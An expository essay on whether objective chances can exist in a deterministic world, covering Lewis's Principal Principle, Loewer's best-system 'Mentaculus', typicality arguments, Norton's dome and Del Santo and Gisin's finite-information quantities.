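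Disturbances can also even out the probabilities when the starting conditions favour one outcome. Suppose the croupier still spins only at speeds that lead to red, but draughts change the number of sectors that pass the pointer. These changes follow a bell curve and do not depend on what the croupier does. If they are typically about half a sector, the probability of red could still be as high as 69%. If they are typically one sector, it is between 49.5% and 50.5%, and if they are typically two, it is within two billionths of one half.

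However, this calculation assumes that the draughts have a smooth distribution and are independent of the croupier. If they always corrected the croupier's mistakes, red would come up even more reliably. The calculation has replaced an assumption about the spins with the same kind of assumption about the air. Strevens makes a similar point about croupiers whose muscles work by chance. That would give us a distribution of speeds, but it would not explain how there can be probabilities in a deterministic world.

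The proposal doesn't explain the direction of time either, because we have to assume that the disturbances are unrelated to the gas before they reach it but not afterwards. Boltzmann made a similar assumption about colliding molecules.

Outside disturbances don't seem to be necessary either, since the theorem of Deng and colleagues applies to spheres with nothing around them. If the surroundings are also deterministic, we can treat the gas and everything that affects it as one larger isolated system. We can then ask why this larger system's microstate isn't one of the rare ones. Adding more surroundings only postpones the question, because nothing surrounds the universe as a whole.

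## Can there be objective chances in a deterministic world?

The theorems about gases use a spread of starting microstates, but mechanics doesn't settle what that spread represents. Jaynes and Myrvold took such a spread to describe reasonable credences. Anyone who takes it to be a feature of the world has to answer the argument that a deterministic world allows no chances other than 0 and 1.

### Zero or one

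Karl Popper and David Lewis both held that a deterministic world has no objective chances other than 0 and 1, but they said little to defend this view. In *Determinism and Chance*, the philosopher Loewer (2001) supplies the argument that if the laws and the complete state of the world at noon already settle every later event, there is no further fact for a probability of 1/2 or 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to describe. Popper thought of a chance as the strength of a situation's tendency to produce a result, and under a deterministic law that strength is always 0 or 1.

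Lewis's own theory of chance leads to the same conclusion by a different argument. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), he asked what you should believe about a coin that somebody will toss at noon. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. It should stay there even if you learn that the coin is lopsided and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided you remain sure about the chance. Such evidence should affect your credence only by changing what you believe about the chance. But if a reliable witness tells you after the toss that the coin landed heads, your credence should be close to 100%.

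Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C stands for the credences of a reasonable person who has no evidence yet, A is an outcome, X is the statement that the chance of A is x, and the vertical line means "given". E is any further evidence that is *admissible*, meaning that it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. The record of earlier tosses is admissible and the witness's report isn't. If you are unsure of the chance, you take an average. Someone who is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80% should have a credence in heads of

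0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

Lewis counted the complete history of the world up to the toss, together with the laws, as admissible evidence. In a deterministic world this produces a contradiction. Call this evidence E, and suppose the chance of heads is 1/2 and the coin is going to land heads. By the Principal Principle, your credence in heads given E should be 1/2. But E entails heads, so by the rules of probability your credence should be 1. Lewis avoided the contradiction by denying that a deterministic world has any chances other than 0 and 1. He still thought that real coin tosses involve chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance.

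Jonathan Schaffer gave the fullest defence of Lewis's conclusion in 2007, and Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) sets out its main arguments before opposing them. Besides the argument from credence, Schaffer argued that if tails has some chance of happening, there should be a possible world where the coin lands tails, with the same laws and the same history up to the toss. Under determinism, there is no such world if the coin in fact lands heads. Schaffer also held that the laws and the history must together entail the chances, and deterministic laws entail only chances of zero or one.

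This conclusion creates a problem for generalizations such as "ice in warm water melts." That seems to be a law, since we rely on it for ice that nobody has made yet. But the equations of motion don't entail it, because some microstates of ice in warm water evolve into a larger piece of ice in warmer water. Physicists set these microstates aside as extremely improbable. Loewer argues that if the probabilities were only somebody's credences, our beliefs would be part of what makes it a law that ice melts, which he finds incredible.

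Popper inferred from the success of statistical mechanics that molecules don't obey deterministic laws. That doesn't follow, because there are deterministic histories in which ice always melts. Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, add that if probability were useful in everyday life only because the fundamental laws are chancy, its usefulness would be compelling evidence against determinism, which it plainly isn't.

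### How much detail to admit

The contradiction arises only if the history of the world is admissible in unlimited detail. Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The Best Humean System for Statistical Mechanics*, reply that the exact microstate, combined with the laws, should be inadmissible by Lewis's own definition. Like the witness's report, it gives information about how the coin will land that doesn't come by way of the chance. The Principal Principle then doesn't apply to anyone who has this information, so the contradiction disappears.

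That reply is consistent, though it doesn't quite fit Lewis's examples. The witness reports something that happened after the toss began, whereas the microstate at noon is a fact about the present, like the coin's lopsidedness. Handfield and Wilson accept more than one answer as legitimate, since they take each chance to be relative to a body of admissible evidence. Relative to a description of how people usually toss coins, the chance of heads is 1/2. Relative to the full microstate, it is 0 or 1. These chances don't conflict, but someone who knows the one based on more detailed evidence should use it.

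Glynn similarly makes chance relative to a level of description, which also answers Schaffer's other two arguments. Suppose two pea plants each carry one dominant and one recessive gene for shape, and the same for colour. By Mendel's laws, their seedling has a probability of 1/2 of inheriting two matching genes for shape and 1/2 for colour, so the chance of a match in both is 1/4. Biologists use these probabilities without first asking whether the atoms in the plants are deterministic. At the level of genes, history and laws entail a chance of 1/4, and worlds with the same genetic history can contain different seedlings. Schaffer would reply that these probabilities are epistemic, though scientifically well founded.

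Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, shows that the probabilities of statistical mechanics would be hard to count as chances even if determinism were false. They are probabilities for the microstate a gas has now. The complete history up to now includes that microstate, so given that history its probability is 1, even if the molecules move by chance. Lyon concludes that these probabilities are objective but aren't chances in Lewis's sense, and he grants that part of this dispute is about the word "chance".

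Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate irreducibility from objectivity, which Lewis kept together. The argument from the Principal Principle shows that under determinism no probability between 0 and 1 is irreducible, since the microstate would always give a better one. It leaves open whether such a probability can be objective. The probability that all 100 molecules are on the left could be 2⁻¹⁰⁰ relative to the macrostate and 0 or 1 relative to the microstate, and both could be facts about the gas.

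But Laplace would have given the same numbers for two observers who know different amounts. To show that the numbers are more than sensible credences, a defender of objective chance has to say which facts about the world make 2⁻¹⁰⁰ the right number for the macrostate.

### The best summary of everything that happens

Lewis had a theory of laws that could supply this fact, although he didn't use it this way. A complete list of everything that ever happens would be very informative but hopelessly complicated, while a few general statements would be simple but leave a lot out. In Lewis's theory, the best system is the set of true statements that best balances simplicity and information, and the laws of nature are the regularities that follow from it. Philosophers call such theories Humean, after David Hume, because they hold that laws only summarise what happens and don't force it to happen.

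A summary may include probabilities, which Lewis judged by their fit, meaning how probable the system makes the actual history. Suppose a coin is tossed 1,000 times in the history of the world and lands heads 503 times, in no particular order. The statement "each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads" is much shorter than a list of the results, and it makes the actual sequence about 10²¹⁹ times more probable than a probability of 0.9 would. A probability of 0.503 would fit slightly better still, but only by about 2%, which hardly justifies the more complicated number. So the chance of heads is 1/2, which is based on the actual frequency but doesn't have to equal it.

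Lewis assumed that chances always concern how one state develops into the next. Loewer saw no reason for this restriction and let the best system include a probability distribution over the *initial* states of the universe. He took the proposal's three parts from Albert:

1. the deterministic laws of motion
2. the past hypothesis, that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy
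3. a uniform distribution, by Liouville measure, over the microstates compatible with that beginning

Loewer named this package the "Mentaculus" after a "probability map of the universe" in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*, according to *The Wentaculus* (2022), which develops a quantum version of the package.

To see how the map works, suppose the universe could have begun in any of 1,000 equally weighted microstates, each with exactly one future. Suppose that 40 of them lead to the large-scale history we have observed, up to a coin toss at noon today, and that 20 of those 40 go on to produce heads. The chance of heads is then 20/40, or 1/2. The actual universe started in one of the 40, and if we knew which one, we would know the result. After the toss, we discard the microstates that lead to the other result and calculate the next chance from those that remain.

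In principle, this gives a probability for anything we can describe in physical terms. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) mentions the probability that France would defend its football World Cup title in 2022. Nobody could calculate that number, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether it was right.

On Loewer's account, the chance that all 100 molecules are on the left is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ because a uniform distribution belongs to the best summary of the universe. The chance would have been different if the universe had gone differently. This gives Loewer an advantage over Jaynes. In a world where entropy always fell, a person who spread their credence evenly over the unknown microstates would still be nearly certain that entropy never falls. On Loewer's account, the best summary of that world would contain some other distribution, or none.

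### One universe or many gases

A probability distribution over the initial states of the universe can support chances for a small box of gas, at least in a simple case. If the universe consisted of a million sealed boxes with 100 molecules in each, and the distribution over its microstates were uniform, the boxes would be statistically independent, because volumes in phase space multiply. Each box would have all its molecules in the left half with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In nearly all of the phase-space volume, 965,000 of the boxes, give or take a few hundred, would have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left. The single distribution therefore yields both the chances for each box and the right frequencies across the boxes.

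Real boxes are more difficult because they have a past. Somebody built them and filled them with gas, and nobody has derived 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for such a box from the state of the early universe. We don't yet have an exact description of that state either. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) points out that Albert's law refers to whichever specific low-entropy beginning cosmologists eventually identify. The paper argues that the more we leave to future physics, the less we achieve by calling the past hypothesis a law.

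Frigg (2008), in *Chance in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, raised two objections to Loewer and concluded that only treating the probabilities as epistemic could answer them. One objection is that the uniform distribution doesn't have the best fit. A distribution concentrated very tightly around the universe's initial microstate would make the actual history almost certain, so it would fit far better.

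In their joint paper, Frigg and Hoefer call the concentrated distribution just as simple as the uniform one. That seems wrong if we have to write it down, because we would need six numbers for every particle in the universe to say where the peak is, and the best system was supposed to replace that kind of list. One could shorten the description to "a peak at the actual initial state", but that phrase refers to the list without giving any of its information. Frigg's objection does show how little the facts constrain Loewer's distribution. There is only one initial microstate, so a uniform distribution has no pattern of initial microstates to summarise, and its place in the best system depends entirely on what it implies about later events.

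Frigg and Hoefer avoid this problem by applying the distribution to ordinary laboratory systems. They represent the starting microstate of every gas of a certain kind that ever exists as a point in the same phase space. Listing all the points would be cumbersome, so a smooth density is used instead. If the points are spread more or less evenly, the simplest adequate density is the uniform one, and the chance of starting in some region is that region's share of the volume. If the points were crowded into one corner, the uniform distribution would fit badly and the usual probabilities would be wrong. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* also begins with general probabilities of this sort, such as the probability that a baseball hitting a window at 40 miles per hour will break it.

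This makes the distribution a summary of many facts instead of one, but for 100 molecules the facts are still very sparse. Each starting microstate is a point in a space of 600 dimensions. If we divide the range of every coordinate in half, we get 2⁶⁰⁰ cells, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Even if the universe contained 10²⁰ such boxes over its whole history, almost every cell would be empty, and we wouldn't expect a single box with all its molecules on the left. So the swarm can confirm that an even split is common, but it can't by itself support a number as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That number comes from the smooth density we chose for its simplicity. (Boxes of 100 and 101 molecules don't even share a phase space, so we would need a separate swarm for each.)

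Frigg and Hoefer still have to explain why a system that already contains deterministic laws should include chances. They answer that a best system is a guide for beings with limited knowledge. They imagine a world that contains only 10 coin tosses, 20 throws of a die and 50 spins of a roulette wheel. A single rule for all gambling devices is better than three separate rules, and three separate rules are better than a system that leaves out the roulette wheel, which accounts for most of the events. Ease of calculation also counts. The laws of motion may determine how every coin lands, but nobody can do the calculation, so adding "heads has probability 1/2" makes the system far simpler to use and only one short line longer.

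This makes chance depend on us to some extent, since a being that could follow every molecule would have no use for the rule. But once we have fixed what counts as simple and informative, people can still be wrong about which rule is best. Schwarz (2014) credits best-system accounts with explaining why chance is so closely tied to frequencies, disorder and reasonable credence, but grants that they fail to vindicate some of our preconceptions about chance.

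### Can a summary explain what it summarises?

Suppose we ask why the ice in a particular glass melted. On a best-system account, it is a law that ice in warm water almost certainly melts, but it is a law partly because the ice in that glass melted. The explanation seems circular, like explaining a football team's win by its position in the final league table.

The circularity is weaker than it looks. One glass makes no noticeable difference to a summary of the whole universe, so the law would hold even if this ice had failed to melt. The law also implies that the melting didn't depend on any special arrangement of the molecules, because nearly every other arrangement would have had the same result. A description of the glass alone doesn't include that information, and a league table contains nothing comparable.

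The reply doesn't work for the pattern as a whole. If we ask why the milk mixed in all of a thousand cups of coffee, the best system implies only that starting microstates are evenly spread, which is what we wanted to understand. Loewer admits that a pattern repeated throughout the universe "cries out for an explanation". He answers that the competing idea that laws govern events and bring them about is left over from a time when people thought of laws of nature as God's commands.

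Even if laws govern events, that wouldn't explain the pattern, because a deterministic law fixes how the universe goes from one state to the next but not its first state. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* calls understanding chances under deterministic laws an open problem for anyone who rejects the Humean view. Both sides have to take the universe's starting state as given, so the objection is a weak reason to prefer either one.

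*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* tries to do without chances in the world altogether. It treats probabilities as the predictions of models and stays neutral about determinism. It argues that even if quantum mechanics gave every coin toss a true probability, we could never find it out, because we would need to know the coin's complete quantum state and account for an enormous number of interactions. It suggests that probabilities seem objective largely because people agree so strongly about how to make predictions. That may well explain why they seem objective, but it doesn't explain why the agreed methods work, which was the reason for wanting objective chances.

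### Nearly all microstates

Other physicists and philosophers give an objective account that doesn't use probability. They call a behaviour typical if it occurs for all microstates except a set of very small measure, and they hold that showing a behaviour to be typical is enough to explain it.

Goldstein (2001), in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, finds this idea in Boltzmann's reply to his critics. For 10²⁰ molecules, the phase-space volume available in a whole box exceeds that available in half the box by a factor with about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits. Almost all of phase space therefore belongs to the equilibrium macrostate. Equilibrium microstates so outnumber the others that a gas would have to be "ridiculously special" to stay away from equilibrium for long, even though the motion doesn't favour any one of them over any other microstate. For Goldstein, this makes the ergodic theorem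 irrelevant. If nearly all microstates have the same pressure, an average over them will give that pressure whether or not the gas visits them all.

The argument from volume has a gap, though. A gas that starts in the left half of its box is in a tiny region of phase space, so a statement could be true of nearly all microstates and still fail for every microstate in that region. We need to know that nearly all the microstates *in the starting macrostate* lead to equilibrium, and this depends on how the molecules move. Goldstein states this stronger conclusion, but counting volumes doesn't prove it. For very thin gases, the theorems of Lanford and of Deng and colleagues come close to proving it.

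A defender of typicality must also justify using Liouville measure to define "nearly all". Goldstein requires a measure that is natural, that doesn't change with time, and that people could have agreed on before they considered the phenomenon to be explained. As we have seen, many measures stay constant over time. But typicality requires much less of a measure than probability does, because it depends only on which sets are tiny. If we use another measure that gives certain regions up to a billion times more weight than Liouville measure does, the microstates with all 100 molecules on the left will still have a measure below 10⁻²¹. Only a measure that puts enormous weight on very thin sets would give a different result, and there is no purely mathematical reason to exclude such measures. *Counting Steps* (2011) treats the justification of the measure as ultimately a form of the problem of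 induction, the question of why we may expect the future to resemble the past.

A harder problem is that "nearly all" isn't enough by itself to justify an expectation. Suppose we label the 100 molecules and record which half of the box each one is in. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, and the microstates that match any one of them take up 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. One of these records is correct, so the gas always belongs to a set as small as the all-left set, and we can't expect it to avoid every small set. Goldstein's requirement that people could have agreed on the measure in advance doesn't help, because the measure is the same in each case. We need a similar requirement for the *sets*, so that we ignore only exceptions that we can describe simply and without looking at the gas first. We can describe "all on the left" this way, but not a record copied from the gas.

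Even then, we need a rule that we should expect typical behaviour. Loewer objects that a measure that guides our beliefs in this way is a probability under another name, and that nobody has explained what "typical" means if not "probable". Goldstein replies by asking what more anyone could reasonably want from an explanation. Every scientific theory has far-fetched alternatives that fit the same evidence, and we ignore them without being able to prove that we should. This is a fair defence of the rule, but the rule is still an extra premise, as Loewer argues. The premise is at least weaker than the statistical postulate, because it applies only to extreme cases.

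Typicality is weaker, so it classifies the 100-molecule probability differently from the other accounts. On this account, it is atypical for all the molecules to be on the left, so we can ignore the possibility. The number 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has no further meaning, and nothing would change if it were 2⁻⁹⁰. Goldstein says the same of larger numbers: if μ only measures typicality, the difference between μ = 1/2 and μ = 3/4 is a distinction "without a difference". Yet physicists use such numbers. They would say that there is an 8% probability of exactly 50 molecules on each side of a box, and they could check this.

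Defenders can recover the 8% by considering many boxes at once. In the universe of a million boxes, the microstates in which fewer than 7% or more than 9% of the boxes are evenly split take up less than one part in 10²⁸⁰ of the volume. It is therefore typical for about 8% of the boxes to be evenly split, and the probability becomes a typical frequency. Loewer objects that scientists also apply probabilities to single events, and that actual frequencies can differ from the probabilities. If there is only one such box, typicality gives us no reason to say 8%.

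The beginning of the universe is also atypical. Goldstein cites an estimate by the physicist Roger Penrose that the possible initial states of our universe take up about one part in 10 to the power of 10¹²³ of the available phase space. If we should expect typical behaviour, we should have expected the universe to start in equilibrium. Goldstein therefore treats the initial state as something like an additional law, and argues that it needn't be contrived. Gravity pulls matter into clumps, and clumped matter has more entropy than evenly spread matter, so a universe that starts with its matter spread evenly has very low entropy. Such a beginning is natural in that it is easy to describe, but it is still extraordinarily rare by phase-space volume, which is the standard for typicality in every other case.

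## Is classical mechanics itself deterministic?

Jaynes, Strevens, Loewer and Goldstein disagree about what probability is, but they all work with laws of motion that give each microstate exactly one future. This premise makes it seem natural to read a probability such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as a measure of ignorance, but it is open to doubt. It would be false if Newton's equations sometimes had several solutions for the same exact starting state, or if a gas never had an exact state.

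### A ball at rest on a dome

Newton's second law gives a body's acceleration at each moment from the force on it. For the body's starting position and velocity to fix its whole motion, the force mustn't change too abruptly from place to place. In 1876 the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz stated a condition that is sufficient:

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ K |x − y|

Here F(x) is the force at the point x, and K is a fixed number that must satisfy the condition for every pair of points. *Is Time Travel Too Strange to Be Possible?* (2017) describes this condition as requiring that the slope of the force function not become too large.

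The philosopher John Norton described a simple case that breaks the condition. A tiny ball, treated as a point, sits at rest on top of a frictionless dome. Let r be its distance from the top, measured along the surface. Norton chose a shape that drops below the top by (2/3g) r^(3/2), where g is the strength of gravity, so that gravity pulls the ball down the slope with an acceleration of

d²r/dt² = √r

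In metres and seconds this is a gentle dome, only 7 centimetres lower at a distance of one metre from the top.

One solution is that the ball stays where it is forever. But for any time T whatsoever, there is another solution, in which the ball stays at the top until T and then moves according to

r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

We can check this by differentiating r once to get the speed, (t − T)³/36, and again to get the acceleration, (t − T)²/12, which equals the square root of r, as the equation requires. So the ball may rest for a second or a thousand years and then roll off in any direction without anything touching it. It would be 7 millimetres from the top one second after it starts moving, and a metre away after three and a half seconds.

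The ball's motion obeys Newton's rule that a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, even though it seems not to. At time T, the force and the acceleration are both zero. At every later moment the ball is already off the top, and the slope accounts for its acceleration, so there is no first moment of motion at which a force is missing.

The motion is easier to understand in reverse, with the ball rolling up the hill and stopping at the top. On an ordinary rounded hill, the acceleration near the top is proportional to the distance r from the top, so if the ball has exactly the right speed to stop there, r shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. Starting a metre away, the ball takes about 7 seconds to come within a millimetre of the top and another 7 to come within a thousandth of a millimetre, and it never arrives. On Norton's dome, it arrives after three and a half seconds and can then stay there for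 any length of time. Since Newton's laws also hold when time is reversed, they must also allow a ball to sit at the top for any length of time and then leave.

Lipschitz's condition fails because √r rises so steeply near zero. If we compare the top with a point one centimetre away, K has to be at least 10. For a point a thousandth of a millimetre away, it has to be at least 1,000, and no number is large enough for all points. Dantas (2018), in *A Note on Norton's Dome*, traces the whole failure to the single point at the top. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (2020) describes a family of hills, due to the philosopher David Malament, on which the acceleration is r raised to a power a. The ball can leave spontaneously for every a between 0 and 1, not just for the square root.

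Norton calls his dome an idealised system "that we do not expect to be realized in the world", in a passage that *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena* (2020) reproduces. Malament doubted both obvious verdicts, that Newtonian mechanics is simply indeterministic and that the dome is simply not a proper Newtonian system.

The failure disappears if the ball has any size at all. The centre of a ball of radius R moves along a curve one radius above the surface, and this curve never bends more sharply than a circle of radius R, even over the top of the dome. The pull on the ball then changes gradually enough to satisfy Lipschitz's condition, so a ball at rest stays at rest. (*Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* (2026) is about balls of this kind.)

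Even a point-sized ball on a perfect dome wouldn't give us a theory of chance, because the equation contains no probabilities. It doesn't make T = 1 second more or less probable than T = 1 year, and we can't spread probability evenly over infinite time. Even if we assumed a constant rate of departure, like the decay rate of radium, the equation wouldn't determine the half-life, because doubling all the times in a solution and multiplying all the distances by 16 gives another solution. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* does obtain probabilities, by replacing continuous time with very small steps and assuming a uniform distribution over slightly disturbed starting states, which is the same kind of assumption that a determinist makes about a gas.

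The nearest counterpart in a gas of hard spheres is a collision in which three spheres touch at the same instant. The rules for collisions between pairs do not determine how the three will rebound. However, the microstates that lead to such collisions fill zero volume in phase space, so the statistical postulate gives them zero probability, and they can't be the source of the probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

### What nineteenth-century physicists could prove

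Norton had rediscovered an old problem. In 1806 the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson pointed out that some forces between particles would allow more than one motion, and Jean-Marie Duhamel discussed such cases in 1845. Both assumed that only one solution could be correct and that the difficulty was finding it.

Boussinesq drew a bolder conclusion in 1878. One of his examples was a particle on top of a dome much like Norton's. Since the equations didn't determine if or when the particle would leave, he thought something else had to. In living things this could be a vital principle, which would follow laws of physiology that couldn't be reduced to physics. In human beings it could be free will, which he took to be undetermined. Joseph Bertrand replied that if a theory allows several futures, the theory must be slightly inaccurate. The effect of giving the ball a size supports Bertrand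 in this case.

Maxwell's argument of 1873 relied on instability rather than on equations with several solutions. He gave the example of a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside. The smallest push can send the rock down and decide which way it falls, but without a push it stays where it is, so Newton's laws still give each exact state a single future. Such cases leave room for free will only if the will can supply the push, whereas on Boussinesq's dome motion can begin without one.

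Few people at the time followed either man. The philosopher Marij van Strien, in an article quoted in *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena*, writes that people seldom doubted determinism as a general principle but did not necessarily base it on a theorem about unique solutions. They could hardly have done so. In 1758 Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit mathematician who stated the idea of determinism before Laplace did, required only that the forces between particles be continuous. That condition is too weak to guarantee a unique solution, since the force on Norton's dome also meets it. Lipschitz published his stronger condition more than sixty years after Laplace's essay.

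Laplace also had in mind a physics in which everything consists of particles that attract or repel each other along the line between them. Most of his followers gave up this programme between about 1815 and 1825. Mechanics also came to use rigid bodies, fluids and elastic solids, and nobody could show in general that the equations for these had unique solutions. For some materials, physicists even made the deformation depend on all the stresses the material had ever undergone, so its present state wasn't enough to predict its behaviour. In 1910 the French mathematician Paul Painlevé called the idea that one must know a system's entire past "the very negation of science".

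Most classical physicists therefore expected determinism but had not established it. This removes one reason for believing in it, that two centuries of successful mechanics had supposedly proved it. But the lack of a proof isn't evidence for chance, because an equation may have a unique solution even if nobody has proved that it does.

### Born's particle in a box

In 1955 Max Born, who had introduced the probability rule of quantum mechanics, argued that classical mechanics isn't deterministic even where its equations have unique solutions. He objected to the exact starting state that the equations require.

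Del Santo adapts an example of Born's, in which a particle bounces back and forth between two walls without losing speed. Suppose its starting position is exact, but its starting velocity is only definite to within a range Δv. After a time t, its possible positions extend over a range of

Δx = t × Δv

If the walls are one metre apart and Δv is 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second, this range is as long as the box after 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years. Parts of the range can overlap because of the bounces, so it may take up to twice as long before the particle could be anywhere in the box. For each extra decimal place to which the velocity is definite, the prediction lasts ten times longer, but it still fails eventually.

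In a gas, precision runs out much faster. If each collision magnifies a small difference in direction about 200 times, it uses up about 2.3 decimal places. Directions definite to a thousand decimal places would lose them all after about 435 collisions, which take less than a ten-millionth of a second in ordinary air. Determinism for a gas therefore requires every position and velocity to have infinitely many definite digits. Schrödinger had already challenged this assumption in 1931, when he expressed doubt about exact velocities.

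Born thought the assumption of exact values had no physical meaning. He argued that saying a length is exactly π centimetres would mean something only if we could distinguish it from lengths that agree with π to any given number of decimals. However good our instruments become, we can always choose enough decimals that no measurement could detect the difference.

Born was right that no measurement could confirm an exact value. But by the same standard, it would also be meaningless to say that a length has *no* digits beyond a certain point, because no measurement could confirm that either. His argument therefore gives us good reason not to claim that experience has shown classical physics to be deterministic, but it lends little support to the claim that classical physics is indeterministic. In the thesis *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2020), van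 der Lugt is sympathetic to Born's conclusion but rejects this argument for it, on the grounds that we can't infer from the limits of measurement how definite the quantities themselves are.

### Digits that are not yet fixed

The physicist Nicolas Gisin and Del Santo have tried to find a better reason. They begin with the principle that information always needs something physical to carry it, such as ink on a page or the charge in a memory chip. Because carriers take up space, they conclude that a finite volume can hold only a finite amount of information. They also cite a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981. In ordinary units, a sphere of radius R that contains an energy E can hold at most

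I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a litre of air this comes to about 2 × 10³⁹ bits, which is enormous but finite.

An exact position can contain far more information. The digits of π go on forever, but a short computer program can produce them all, so π contains little information. Nearly all other real numbers have digits that no program shorter than the digits themselves could produce. If the distance between two marks on a rod were such a number, the rod would contain infinitely much information. They argue that physical quantities therefore can't be real numbers.

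Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, consider several replacements for the real numbers. Cutting every number off after a fixed number of digits would require a new constant of nature, and the result would depend on whether we measure in inches or centimetres. Using only fractions would rule out a perfect square with sides of length 1, since its diagonal, √2, is not a fraction. They admit that using fractions would not remove determinism either, because all the digits of a fraction are settled from the start.

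They prefer what they call finite-information quantities. The first binary digits of such a quantity are settled. Each later digit has only a *propensity*, an objective tendency to become 1, and from some point on all the propensities are 1/2. For example, a quantity might begin 0.1011, with a propensity of 0.3 for the fifth digit and 1/2 for every later digit. On their measure, each settled digit contains one bit, the fifth contains about 0.12 bits, and the rest contain none, for a total of about 4.12 bits.

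If we take the quantity as the starting point for repeated doubling, its binary digits become, one by one, heads (0) or tails (1). The first four results are certain to be tails, heads, tails, tails. The fifth has a 30% chance of being tails, and every later one is like the toss of a fair coin. If the starting point were a real number, Laplace's all-knowing intelligence could read off the whole series in advance. Here the digits from the fifth on don't have values yet, so two systems in exactly the same state can go on to behave differently, and the probabilities are irreducible in the strict sense.

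Del Santo and Gisin add that Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which Zermelo used against Boltzmann, can't be derived for such quantities, because it assumes an exact starting point. But this doesn't stop a gas from returning to half of its box. The balls in the Ehrenfests' urns move entirely at random, yet they all eventually return to the first urn.

The new theory has a problem that the old one lacks. When somebody measures a length more finely, digits that were open have to become settled and stay settled, and the problem is to explain when and why this happens. Del Santo and Gisin call this the classical measurement problem, after the long-standing puzzle of how a quantum measurement comes to have a single result. They suggest that the digits may become settled spontaneously as time passes, or when a large-scale object such as a measuring device requires it, but they don't give an equation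 for either process.

The resemblance to quantum mechanics goes further. Del Santo and Gisin (2024), in *Which features of quantum physics are not fundamentally quantum*, argue that several supposedly quantum puzzles appear in any theory with open quantities. One is that when a widely spread particle turns up in one place, it instantly loses the possibility of turning up anywhere else. Another is a kind of entanglement. Suppose two distant particles have positions that are open by amounts Δa and Δb, but the distance between them is open by only Δl. In a simple model, these amounts are related by

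(Δb)² = (Δa)² + (Δl)²

If Δa is 4 millimetres and Δl is 3 millimetres, then Δb is 5 millimetres. If the first particle's position then becomes definite to within 2 millimetres, Δb immediately falls to about 3.6 millimetres, however far away the second particle is.

The same paper attributes other quantum effects to incompatible quantities, such as position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where making one more definite generally makes the other less so. Classical quantities don't restrict each other in this way, even if their later digits are undetermined. Such a classical theory therefore has no uncertainty principle and can't violate Bell's inequalities, which limit how strongly distant results can be correlated if they are settled locally in advance. Indeterminism alone doesn't account for these features of quantum mechanics.

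### Does finite information lead to chance?

Del Santo and Gisin's argument depends on treating a limit on storing information as a limit on the physical quantities themselves. Van der Lugt finds some of the usual physical arguments against real numbers incorrect, or at least incomplete. One weakness is that Bekenstein's formula for the limit contains Planck's constant. In a purely classical world that constant would be zero and there would be no limit. So while the formula may be a reason to doubt that our own world has infinitely precise states, it gives no reason to think that classical mechanics by itself is indeterministic.

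Kwok (2020) objects on more philosophical grounds, in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, that Del Santo and Gisin attack a straw man. A determinist has to believe that a pencil has a definite length, but not that it contains an endless string of digits. The digits depend on the unit, since the same pencil can measure √2 in one unit and exactly 1 in another.

Choosing a convenient unit works well for one pencil but less well for two, because the ratio of their lengths doesn't depend on the unit. A gas has an enormous number of such ratios, and no choice of units makes them all simple. Kwok is still right that somebody has to show that a ratio between two lengths contains information in the sense that a memory chip does. Storing a library in a rod and reading it back would require placing and measuring the marks with unlimited precision.

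Changing units also raised a problem for the first version of the theory, which treated the open digits as independent of each other. In 2020 Callegaro, Pennecchi and Bich showed that digits that are independent in one unit may not be independent in another. Suppose a length is somewhere between zero and one foot, and all its binary digits are open. In yards, the same length is between 0 and 1/3. The probability that its second binary digit is 1 is then 1/4, and the probability that its third is 1 is 3/8. But they can't both be 1, because the length would then be at least 3/8 of a yard, which is more than a foot. In *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"* (2020), Del Santo and Gisin gave a new definition that allows such dependence, but acknowledged that it leaves some fundamental questions open. The problem is in how the theory is formulated and doesn't refute the idea behind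 it.

The most damaging criticism is that an indefinite state doesn't by itself lead to chance. Fraser and Miller (2025), in *From Classical to Quantum Indeterminacy, and Back*, show how to describe classical systems whose quantities are definite only up to some precision, without changing the equations of motion. The theory remains deterministic. If the velocity of Born's particle is indefinite by 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second, for example, its state is a small region of phase space. Newton's laws stretch this region into a longer and thinner one, and they determine exactly which one. After several centuries the particle's position is completely indefinite, but the laws determine this too. Chance comes in only if the spread-out state sometimes shrinks to one of its parts, and this requires a further law. Del Santo and Gisin themselves say in the 2019 paper that one way of supplying this law would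 seem to require modifying the dynamical equations.

Fraser and Miller also point out that one can consistently fill in the missing digits of a classical quantity without changing any prediction. Representing the quantity with a real number does this. For quantum quantities, theorems rule out the simplest ways of filling in the missing values.

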